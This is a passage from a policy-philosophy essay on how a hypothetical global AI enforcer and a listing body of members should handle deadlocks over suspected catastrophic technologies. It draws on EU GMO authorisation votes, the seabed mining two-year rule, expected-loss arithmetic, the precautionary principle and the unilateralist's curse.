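The main evidence on this kind of rule comes from EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), mostly crops whose genes scientists have altered. Nobody may sell a GMO in the EU without an authorisation, so the law in effect treats the whole category as suspect. A company submits an application with its data, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a standing committee and, if that vote doesn't settle the matter, again in an appeal committee. To approve or reject the draft, they need a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the outcome is "no opinion".

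The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reported that the states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GMO since the 2003 regulation on modified food and feed came into force. They seldom deadlock in other fields. In 2012, EU committees of this type held 1,946 votes across all subjects, and only 82, about 4 per cent, ended with no opinion. In February 2014, 19 states opposed a genetically modified maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained, which was still not a qualified majority against it.

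Companies produced the evidence, as supporters of the burden-of-proof argument hope, but the states still disagreed. The European Commission found that most of the objections reflected national concerns rather than the science. The political scientists Mühlböck and Tosun analysed the votes from 2004 to 2014 and found that ministers were less likely to support an application when their public was more worried about GMOs. Ministers from ecological parties were more likely to vote against. Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg opposed every application, and Finland supported every one.

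Pure presumptive prohibition would have kept all these products off the market. Many of them reached it because EU law gives an applicant the right to a decision within a reasonable time. After a "no opinion", the Commission had to either authorise the product or refuse it. By April 2015, the EU had authorised 58 genetically modified foods and feeds, according to EUbusiness' *GMOs in the EU* (2015).

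People disagree about how much choice the Commission had. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) explains that until 2011 the Commission had to adopt its draft after a failed vote, but that it has since been free not to. The Commission says it had no legal grounds for an EU-wide ban on products that EFSA considered safe. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2017) replied that a duty to decide does not require the Commission to reach a particular decision, and that it may change its drafts when they lack support.

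The Commission also didn't always make a decision when it had a duty to. The states had already split over maize 1507 in 2009, and the Commission then stopped pursuing the application. The developer, Pioneer, sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. In April 2015, more than a year after the second failed vote, farmers still could not legally grow the maize. The only modified crop with a valid authorisation for cultivation was another maize, MON810. So the original prohibition mostly held for growing crops, but the Commission's decisions largely lifted it for food and animal feed.

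Many governments seem to have been comfortable with this arrangement, and Germany and others often abstained. Failed votes went to the Commission, which usually granted authorisation, so Mühlböck and Tosun describe abstention as a softer form of approval that let a government deny responsibility for the result. In a clearance vote where a tie leaves the block in place, abstaining would instead help keep the technology blocked.

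### The failed reform and the position in 2026

In 2016, the European Commission's president complained that it had to decide whether to ban glyphosate, a weedkiller, because the member states could not. The following year, the Commission proposed new rules for the appeal committee. Abstentions would no longer count, ministers could hold a further round, and the public would learn how each state had voted. *Reform of the Comitology Regulation* (Mańko, 2021) counted 86 cases before the appeal committee from 2011 to 2018, of which 79 ended with no opinion. All twelve cases in 2018 ended that way, and the Commission still adopted eleven measures.

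The reform then stalled as well, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Maastricht University's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) argues that the Commission had mainly wanted to shift the blame for controversial decisions. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official in October 2025. It also ended a 2015 plan to let individual states ban genetically modified food and feed that the EU had authorised, similar to the right they already had over cultivation.

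The states again reached no opinion in 2026, when they voted on a maize called NK603 × T25 on 27 April and 2 June, and the Commission renewed the maize's authorisation on 29 June. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), a resolution of 8 July, called on the Commission to reverse this. The EU had first authorised the maize in 2015, and EFSA had found no new hazards since. Parliament objected that the assessments lacked long-term toxicity studies and a detailed analysis of combined effects, and it invoked the precautionary principle, which supports acting before scientists have settled whether a danger exists. The complaint may be sound, but opponents could still name missing studies more than ten years after the first authorisation, and they will always be able to ask for another.

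Parliament also wants the Commission to stop authorising GMOs whenever the states fail to reach a qualified majority. That would be presumptive prohibition, since a deadlocked application would fail with no tie-breaker. Parliament passed 74 resolutions objecting to authorisations during its two previous terms, but the Commission has kept authorising GMOs.

The states still disagree about GMOs, but fewer plants will need their votes because EU legislators adopted a separate law in June 2026 for plants made with newer gene-editing techniques. A plant will get similar treatment to a conventional crop if its genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026). The law's entry into force on 16 July 2026 is followed by two years of preparation,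 according to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026).

### The tie-breaker becomes the legislator

The member states formally had the last word on GMOs whenever they could agree, but the Commission has had it in practice for two decades. When votes on a subject fail, the body that decides afterwards makes the law on that subject.

Giving this role to the protective AI would make it the legislator for the technologies that divide people most, even if ties were rare. In Europe, only about 4 per cent of committee votes were ties, but these included every vote on GMOs. However well informed the AI was, it would have to decide, for example, whether a medical benefit was worth a small risk of disaster, and the list was meant to keep such judgements away from it.

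Members would soon learn to predict the AI's decisions. If they expected it to side with the 58 who want a ban, those 58 would have no reason to compromise, and the others could abstain and blame the AI. The Commission at least answers to a parliament and to courts, and Pioneer could sue it and win. A protective AI would need similar accountability, and a court order against it would only be useful if the AI were built to obey.

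Presumptive prohibition doesn't give the AI this role. The AI only keeps the block in place until the members lift it or make it permanent, so the power stays with the members who refuse clearance.

### A two-year limit on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters. Its rules bar companies from mining there without an approved plan and a contract. The ISA has been working on regulations for commercial mining since 2014, and the industry is effectively on hold until it finishes them.

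States had prepared for such a delay in a 1994 agreement that modified the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under its "two-year rule", a state whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan may ask the ISA's Council to complete the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline while a company's application is waiting, it "shall" still "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan, using the convention, the agreement's principles and any regulations it has provisionally adopted.

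The Pacific state of Nauru made this request in late June 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023 that the Council missed. A few months before the deadline, the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Written comments for the informal intersessional dialogue on the possible scenarios* argued that approval would not be automatic. It said that a Council that must "consider" an application may also reject it, or postpone it until environmental standards are ready. Provisional approval would not be a contract either, so the company still could not start mining. If the institute is right, the rule can force the Council to debate an application but not to permit mining. However, the word "shall" suggests that the Council must approve the application, and a company could use that wording to argue its case.

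That case has not arisen, because the company most likely to bring it, a Canadian firm called The Metals Company with a subsidiary in Nauru, turned to the United States in 2025 instead. The US has not joined the convention, and a 1980 US law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue permits for mining in international waters. President Trump had ordered agencies to speed up such permits in April 2025, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that mining on one country's authority alone would violate international law.

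By the end of July 2026, the regulations were still unfinished and 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). The Council will resume negotiations in March 2027. At the July meeting, the Council extended an exploration contract held by The Metals Company's Nauru subsidiary. Mongabay reports that the company's American subsidiary wants US permits for many of the same areas, so the company can pursue mining through both the international and US systems.

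NOAA has already certified an exploration application from the American subsidiary, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on a combined application to explore and to mine commercially (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That decision concerns certification, which is a step towards the permit, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*.

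Many other companies with ISA exploration contracts have spent much less than they planned and blame the missing regulations, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Asbestos gained businesses and governments to defend it while it remained legal, whereas seabed mining has had to wait and some of its potential defenders are losing interest. The position of a minority that keeps a technology blocked may therefore strengthen over time, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

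### A block with no way out

A global AI enforcer would leave no exit like the one through Washington. That is the reason for having the AI if the technology is catastrophic, but if it is harmless, people everywhere lose its benefits and a way of discovering the mistake. Europeans who refuse to grow modified crops can still see what happens where others grow them. Most of the EU's imported soya comes from countries where about 90 per cent of soybean land is planted with modified varieties. Under a worldwide block, no country could provide such evidence, so whatever might persuade the last few members would have to come from contained tests.

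An exit also limits what a blocking minority can demand. ISA members who hold out for perfect regulations risk companies mining under American permits instead. That risk has not been enough to get the regulations finished, but it gives the holdouts a reason to compromise. If an AI enforced the block, 34 members could refuse clearance indefinitely and demand almost anything in return for their votes. Those seeking clearance would have no other country to apply to, so they would have to win over the listing body or change the AI's mandate.

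## Which mistake costs more, a wrong permission or a wrong block?

A wrong permission could end civilisation, while a wrong block would deprive the whole world of something useful, possibly for decades. But wrong blocks would be far more common, because most suspected technologies will presumably turn out to be harmless. The standard way to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent smaller loss is to multiply each loss by its probability and choose the option with the lower total.

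### Comparing the expected losses

The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the technology is catastrophic;
- *h*, the yearly chance that a catastrophic technology, once allowed, causes its catastrophe;
- *L*, the loss if it does;
- *B*, the yearly benefit of a safe technology over the best alternative;
- *T*, the length of the deadlock in years;
- *D*, the cost of enforcing the block.

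A dangerous technology gets through *T* years without a catastrophe with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. Blocking is therefore better when

*p*[1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*]*L* > (1 − *p*)*BT* + *D*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *h* is 2 per cent, *T* is five years, *L* is 8 billion lives and *B* is 50,000 lives a year. *D* is zero because the AI already watches for listed technologies. If the technology is dangerous, the catastrophe has a 9.6 per cent chance of happening within the five years, so allowing the technology leads to an expected 769 million deaths. If it is safe, blocking it leads to 250,000 deaths. The expected losses from allowing and blocking are equal when *p*, the chance that the technology is dangerous, is about 1 in 3,000. If *p* is higher, the AI should block the technology.

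An AI that blocked technologies at exactly this level of suspicion would block about 3,000 safe ones for every dangerous one. Each wrong block would lead to 250,000 deaths, and together the wrong blocks would lead to as many deaths as the one correct block could be expected to prevent.

The break-even chance depends on how long the deadlock lasts and how quickly a dangerous technology does its damage:

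| Length of deadlock | Break-even *p* if *h* = 2% | Break-even *p* if *h* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5 years | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 20 years | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 50 years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

A longer deadlock weakens the case for blocking, because the lost benefits keep growing while the catastrophe can happen only once. The effect is slight for a slow danger but large for a fast one, because a fast danger would probably cause the catastrophe in the first few years, so extending the block beyond then would prevent little additional harm.

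The size of the loss matters more. If the catastrophe kills 15 per cent of the world's population, just enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, the break-even chance for a five-year deadlock rises to about 1 in 460. If it kills everyone, and 1,000 future people would otherwise have lived for every person alive now, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 3 million. Future generations make this much difference only if everyone dies, because the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could still have descendants.

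On the original figures, almost any sincere disagreement about the facts would favour a block. If 34 members put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other 66 put it at zero, the average is about 1 in 300, ten times the break-even chance. The formula leaves things out, notably the harm from a mandate that grows with each block. A more basic problem is that the members' percentages may not mean much.

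### Why nobody can estimate a chance of 1 in 3,000

Insurers estimate small risks by counting past cases, but there is no such record for technologies that end civilisation. Suppose historians identified 1,000 inventions comparable to the suspect one, none of which had destroyed the world. By the same arithmetic as for harmless trials, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance per invention was below about 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 3,000, they would need roughly 9,000 comparable inventions. Even that record could understate the risk, because if an invention had ended the world, nobody would be left to count it.

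Experts can instead work out the risk from theory, but the result depends on whether their theory is right. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. One reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the report contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 per cent. That reader's estimate of the risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. A second reader, who puts the chance of a mistake at 5 per cent, gets about 1 in 2,000. On the invented figures, the first reader should allow the technology and the second should block it, although both accept the same report and differ only slightly in how far they trust it.

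Sensible people could hold either view, and more research on the technology might not resolve their disagreement. The formula is still useful for showing which assumptions matter and roughly how much, but the AI can't use it to determine whether a real technology falls above or below 1 in 3,000.

### What waiting is worth

Another argument for blocking is that it leaves time to learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop wilderness, where going ahead is permanent but more information may arrive later. Claude Henry independently developed the same idea that year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

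Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings a benefit of 10 this year. From next year on, it has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −500, and once people have started using it they can't go back. Its expected future value is 90 − 50 = 40, so starting now is worth 50. Someone who ignores the chance of learning more thinks that waiting is worth only 40, since they would start next year anyway. But if research will show by then which value is correct, they can start only if it is 100, which makes waiting worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The quasi-option value is the difference, 90 − 40 = 50.

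Fisher and Hanemann (*Quasi-Option Value*, 1985) show that a planner who ignores future information always understates the case for waiting. They also stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. If the technology in the example brought 60 this year instead of 10, starting now would be worth 100, more than waiting.

The argument holds only if whoever waits will act sensibly on what they learn, and it is doubtful that a deadlocked listing body would. If the research shows that the technology is safe but the body lifts the block only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 90*q*. Waiting is then better than starting now only if *q* is above 56 per cent. In the European Union, favourable safety assessments of modified crops never produced a qualified majority for approval. Waiting for safety research is also worth little when the members disagree about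 values rather than facts.

The expected-loss formula has a similar weakness, because it counts a catastrophe as prevented if it doesn't happen during the deadlock. If nobody learns anything in five years and the members then approve the technology out of fatigue, the same danger starts five years later. Five more years of life for everyone are worth a great deal, but much less than avoiding the catastrophe.

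It also matters whether people can learn about a technology without developing it. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of oil off California, drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. When learning requires some development, the chance to learn favours a little development over none. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental harm is usually different, because scientists can study it without building anything. For a protective AI, this supports exempting contained laboratory tests from a block, as long as no single test could cause the catastrophe.

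### How reversible are the two mistakes?

A block can do permanent harm even if the AI could lift it within minutes of a vote. People may die waiting for a medicine, a research team that has lost its funding may never come together again, and a treatment for an epidemic is of little use once the epidemic has passed. The OECD notes more generally that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when a company has bought equipment that has only one use.

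A protective AI may be able to reverse a wrong permission. Ordinary regulators struggle to recall a product that has spread around the world, but the AI could seize every copy of a machine as soon as the members listed it. If the machine is also slow to do harm, allowing it for a year while research continues risks relatively little. Seizure would work much less well against an organism that reproduces in the wild, or a recipe that thousands of people have memorised.

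Both mistakes can cause permanent loss, but people who survive a wrong block can recognise the mistake and choose differently next time, however many others it harmed, whereas a wrong permission could lead to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to do so. This seems to me the best argument for treating the two mistakes unequally, though it applies only to technologies that could cause such a catastrophe.

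### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which the European Parliament invoked against modified maize, comes in many versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two of the best known. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use scientific uncertainty to excuse delaying affordable precautions. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

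When 58 members want a ban and 42 do not, the Rio version of the precautionary principle rebuts only the objection that a ban should wait for proof. It doesn't require the AI to block anything. The Wingspread version comes close to prohibiting a technology by default.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and that states must therefore regulate AI even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. If they are right, members of a listing body might have a legal duty to act on a suspected catastrophe. But that duty would fall on states, and it doesn't settle what an enforcer should do when those states can't agree.

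In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson split the precautionary principle into three parts, which specify how bad the feared damage must be, how much evidence must link the activity to it, and what the remedy is. A rule for deadlocks must specify all three, and most of the argument is about the evidence. Manson showed that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, the rule both requires and forbids the remedy, because the remedy could also lead to catastrophe.

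Stephen Gardiner's version, from 2006, starts from maximin, a decision rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is absurdly cautious. It prefers a choice that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, even when the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner therefore uses it only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

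- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

A suspected catastrophic technology will often meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone whose child needs the blocked treatment cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and so may the 42 members who voted against a ban. Gardiner says that disagreement about climate change is mostly about whether the conditions hold, and the same would probably be true in a listing body. His version is useful for explaining what the members are arguing about, but it doesn't end the deadlock.

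Some philosophers doubt that any single rule captures precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a range of practical habits, like those of navigators, fits people's intuitions better than Gardiner's version. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that other philosophers have become more sympathetic to a principle limited to catastrophes.

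Daniel Steel keeps Manson's three parts but requires them to match, so that a greater harm or better evidence justifies a stronger remedy. In the version quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), society should phase out or heavily restrict an activity if it has a scientifically plausible way to cause a catastrophe. The remedy must pass the same test, and among the remedies that pass, Steel prefers the least costly. A protective AI following this version might allow a technique in a few guarded laboratories rather than block it everywhere, if that removed the danger.

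### Does precaution also forbid the block?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Every option, including doing nothing and the precaution itself, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. Under such a principle, the AI could not allow the technology, because it might be catastrophic, or block it, because people might die without it. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by noticing only some of the risks, usually the more frightening ones.

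An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows that even careful people can disagree about which option is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might make no difference. The chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. Hansson rates that harm at −5 and the lake's death at −12. Maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option, favours leaving the lake alone, because a dead lake with bad water (−17) is worse than a dead lake. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret favours adding the chemical, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved would be a bigger regret than harming the animals needlessly. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary.

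Steel replies to Sunstein that the rule used to justify a remedy must not also forbid it. Suppose the AI may act whenever there is a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe. A suspected virus technique meets that condition, so the principle recommends blocking it. If the block delays a treatment that saves 50,000 people a year by five years, the result is terrible but doesn't devastate civilisation, so the principle doesn't forbid the block. Because this version of the principle counts only catastrophes, the patients' deaths play no part in deciding whether to block, though they can still affect which remedy is least harmful.

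Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, avoids the contradiction without ignoring ordinary losses. In her theory, a person can reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies, while still giving some weight to good ones. She compares a 10 per cent chance of becoming a successful musician, worth 10, with a 99 per cent chance of becoming a successful lawyer, worth 1. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. A cautious person who squares the probability of the better outcome values music at 0.1 and law at 0.98.

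In the five-year example above, the same cautious weighting roughly doubles the importance of the catastrophe, so the break-even chance falls from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 6,000. This change is fairly small compared with the effect of a different *L*. The AI would still permit a technology if its benefits were large enough.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes giving bad outcomes extra weight, even when the probabilities are known, from being pessimistic about probabilities that nobody knows. A listing body might be cautious for either reason, or both.

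Buchak also argues that someone choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. A protective AI acts for everybody, so her argument seems to favour blocking. But her simple climate model concerns a disaster that harms future people, while a block could kill people alive now, whose attitudes to risk are just as unknown. A patient with a fatal disease may think the block is the worst outcome.

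### Blocking a technology that would have protected people

Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and can close when people develop an affordable defence. If the AI blocks that defence on suspicion, the vulnerability stays open longer.

This could easily happen in biology. A method for designing viruses might help a terrorist start a pandemic, but it might also let doctors produce a vaccine within days of an outbreak. Suppose the method, if safe, would lower the yearly chance of a different catastrophe of the same size by 1 in 1,000. Each year of blocking then leads to an expected 8 million deaths in addition to the 50,000, and the break-even chance rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20. If the reduction is only 1 in 100,000 a year, the break-even chance is about 1 in 1,200.

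Counting future generations no longer strengthens the case for blocking a technology like this by much, because it raises the losses on both sides. If the block itself could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, it also fails the test in Steel's version of the precautionary principle, which then can't justify the block at that standard of evidence.

Developers would soon learn to describe their products as protection against something. The listing body should therefore hold claimed defences to the same standard as claimed dangers, and require an explanation of how the defence would work and what other defences exist. If a slightly slower vaccine method is already available, blocking a new one does far less harm than the new method's total benefits would suggest.

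### When the loss is so large that any suspicion is enough

The larger *L* is, the less evidence the formula requires. If extinction would prevent the lives of a million future people for every person alive now, the break-even chance in the five-year example is about 1 in 3 billion. Few people could justifiably be more certain than that about anything complicated. The AI would have to block a new paint because of an anonymous letter saying, without explanation, that the paint will end the world, unless it put the chance that the letter was right below 1 in 3 billion.

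This is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The usual objection applies here too, because another letter could claim that *blocking* the paint will end the world. With losses this large and evidence this weak, the AI's decision would depend on small differences between made-up numbers.

The usual solution is a minimum standard of evidence. The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Gardiner includes this among his conditions, and Steel asks for a plausible mechanism. The philosopher David Resnik wants scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, such as a precedent, an analogy with something known, or a fit with established theory. He points out that a plausible threat may still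 be very improbable.

The standard is easier to apply than the formula because experts can judge whether a suspicion comes with a mechanism that fits known physics or biology without deciding whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The letter about the paint doesn't meet the standard, but a detailed account of how an engineered virus could spread does, even if the person who gives it thinks that outcome is unlikely.

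But once a suspicion meets the standard, a very large *L* again outweighs almost any benefit, except where the blocked technology would itself prevent a catastrophe. The AI would therefore block nearly any technology that raised such a suspicion. The outcome would depend mostly on how strict the standard was and how often the people applying it made mistakes. The standard would also miss a real danger whose mechanism nobody yet understood.

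Some versions of precaution give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended something similar, arguing that pessimistic forecasts should count for more than optimistic ones. Critics reply that this practice would distort people's beliefs over time. It would also make a protective AI count the severity of the catastrophe twice, since *L* already includes it. The AI should report its best estimate and let the members decide how cautious to be.

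### How often have regulators raised false alarms?

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged examples from the literature and interviews for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Most of the cases came from a handful of works, several by prominent critics of regulation, as Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A case counted as a real false alarm only if authorities had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

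Their published list of cases breaks down like this:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

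The other three false alarms were about food irradiation, a maize disease expected to return in 1971 and a swine flu epidemic expected in 1976. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle.

The four false alarms make up less than 5 per cent of the 88 cases, but that figure depends heavily on the undecided cases, which include modified crops. Among only the cases classified as real risks or false alarms, 4 out of 32, or about 13 per cent, were false. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 88 would have been false alarms. The definition also makes a false alarm hard to confirm, because scientists can seldom show that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

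Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study also called many uncertain risks real. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. Such criteria could count false alarms as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but remain confident that there are few false alarms. The starting list gives them some support, since critics of regulation had every reason to pick their best examples. The study is better evidence that critics exaggerate than evidence of how often precaution goes wrong.

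Only two of the four false alarms resemble a block. In the other two, the government started a programme in 1976 to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, and had farmers plant more maize in response to the maize disease. About 40 million people received the flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disorder. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases of the disorder, six of them fatal. The feared epidemic never came. The case shows that a precaution can kill people, as Sunstein's objection suggests.

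Food irradiation is the closest parallel. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found problems in animals fed irradiated food, and approved no new uses until the early 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. Hansen and Tickner think the mistake did little harm (*B* in the formula was small), because better hygiene could also prevent food poisoning. They also argue that regulators can catch unnecessary regulation quickly, but this halt lasted more than a decade.

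The sample is a poor guide to unprecedented technologies. Most of the alarms concerned products already in use, so scientists could study exposed workers, consumers or laboratory animals, which nobody can do for an invention that has never left the laboratory. An invention that regulators stopped early might also never appear in a critic's book, because nobody would know what the world had lost. The 88 cases include many real risks, but none of the inventions destroyed civilisation, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often a suspicion that an invention would do so is right.

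If black balls are very rare, most alarms about them will be false, even when careful experts raise them. Under the expected-loss formula, blocking can still be justified if each wrong block does little harm. With the invented figures, up to about 3,000 wrong blocks are justified for every correct one. The harm from a single wrong block then matters more than the proportion of blocks that are wrong. A block that lasts 50 years instead of five leads to 2.5 million deaths, even if the technology was harmless.

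## Who should decide that an unlisted technology is suspect?

Under presumptive prohibition, the AI leaves a new technology alone until someone declares it suspect, then blocks it. Any 34 of the listing body's 100 members can keep the block in place by refusing clearance, but they can't block a technology that nobody has declared suspect. Whoever can declare a technology suspect therefore holds much of the power that the listing vote has under presumptive permission.

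### Four possible triggers

Letting the AI decide alone is fastest. It could stop a technique within minutes of noticing it, which matters if the technique could cause a catastrophe within hours. But when the listing body is split, no one else has made a decision, so the AI's suspicion stands until the split ends. The AI would again be judging which technologies are threats, the task that the list took away from it, and it would need only 34 members to agree.

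A panel of technical experts would be slower, but it could question the developer and publish its reasons. The Rotterdam Convention's Chemical Review Committee is a similar panel, though its recommendation only puts a chemical on the agenda. If a recommendation stopped all trade at once, countries that already complain about the committee's evidence would fight over who sat on it. Members deadlocked over a technology may also disagree about which experts to appoint. The panel could also split, so it needs its own deadlock rule.

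The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a single state start an inquiry. Any member may ask the head of the OPCW to launch a "challenge" inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. *CWC treaty article 09* also lets a state ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state may request a special session of all the members.

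States don't always use such powers. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked about the American-led missile strike on Syria in 2018. He wanted to know why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical facilities to bomb them. A state with the power to block technologies would probably be less restrained, because it could use a block to hold back a rival's industry. In a body split 58 to 42, at least one of the 58 would almost certainly use that power. A single state could block a technology that the other 99 members wanted, at least until they voted.

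The rule could instead require several states to act together. The nuclear test-ban treaty published by the CTBTO has such a rule for special sessions, which any state may request with the support of a majority of the parties. For a protective AI, the effect would depend on how many states are required. If the number is 34 or fewer, any group large enough to refuse clearance can also start the block, so the requirement changes nothing in a deadlock. If it is 51, the deadlock rule becomes close to a majority vote. The AI then blocks a technology that 58 members oppose but not one that 45 oppose, even though those 45 could have refused clearance.

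### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a general problem. When many people can each take an action alone, whoever takes it tends to be the person who most overestimates its value, even if all of them want what is best for everyone.

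In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at about 16 per cent, four people are enough to bring that chance to about half.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can stop something good, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. A single-state trigger would give every state a similar veto over new technologies.

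Suppose ten judges assess a safe technology independently, and each wrongly suspects it 5 per cent of the time. If one judge can start a block, the AI blocks the technology with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If two judges must agree, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. The price is that the AI may miss more real dangers, depending on how easily each judge can spot them:

| Judges who must agree | Safe technology blocked | Danger caught if each judge spots it 60% of the time | Danger caught if each judge spots it 20% of the time |
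|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99% | 89% |
| 2 | 9% | Over 99% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 32% |

Asking for a second opinion does almost no harm when the danger is fairly plain, but it does a lot when only an unusually perceptive judge would see it.

The number of judges required to start a block must also grow with the total number of judges. If any one of the 100 members of the listing body could start a block, and each had the same 5 per cent error rate, they would block a safe technology more than 99 per cent of the time. Requiring two members would reduce this only to about 96 per cent, while requiring ten would reduce it to about 3 per cent.

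These figures hold only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and they won't if they all rely on the same report. States that join in declaring a technology suspect should therefore have to show that they have examined separate evidence.

The judges could also correct for the curse themselves. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that when any one of many actors can block a project, each should raise its estimate of the project's benefit. A judge about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted. But this helps only if the judges are sincere, and a state protecting its industry has no reason to follow the advice.

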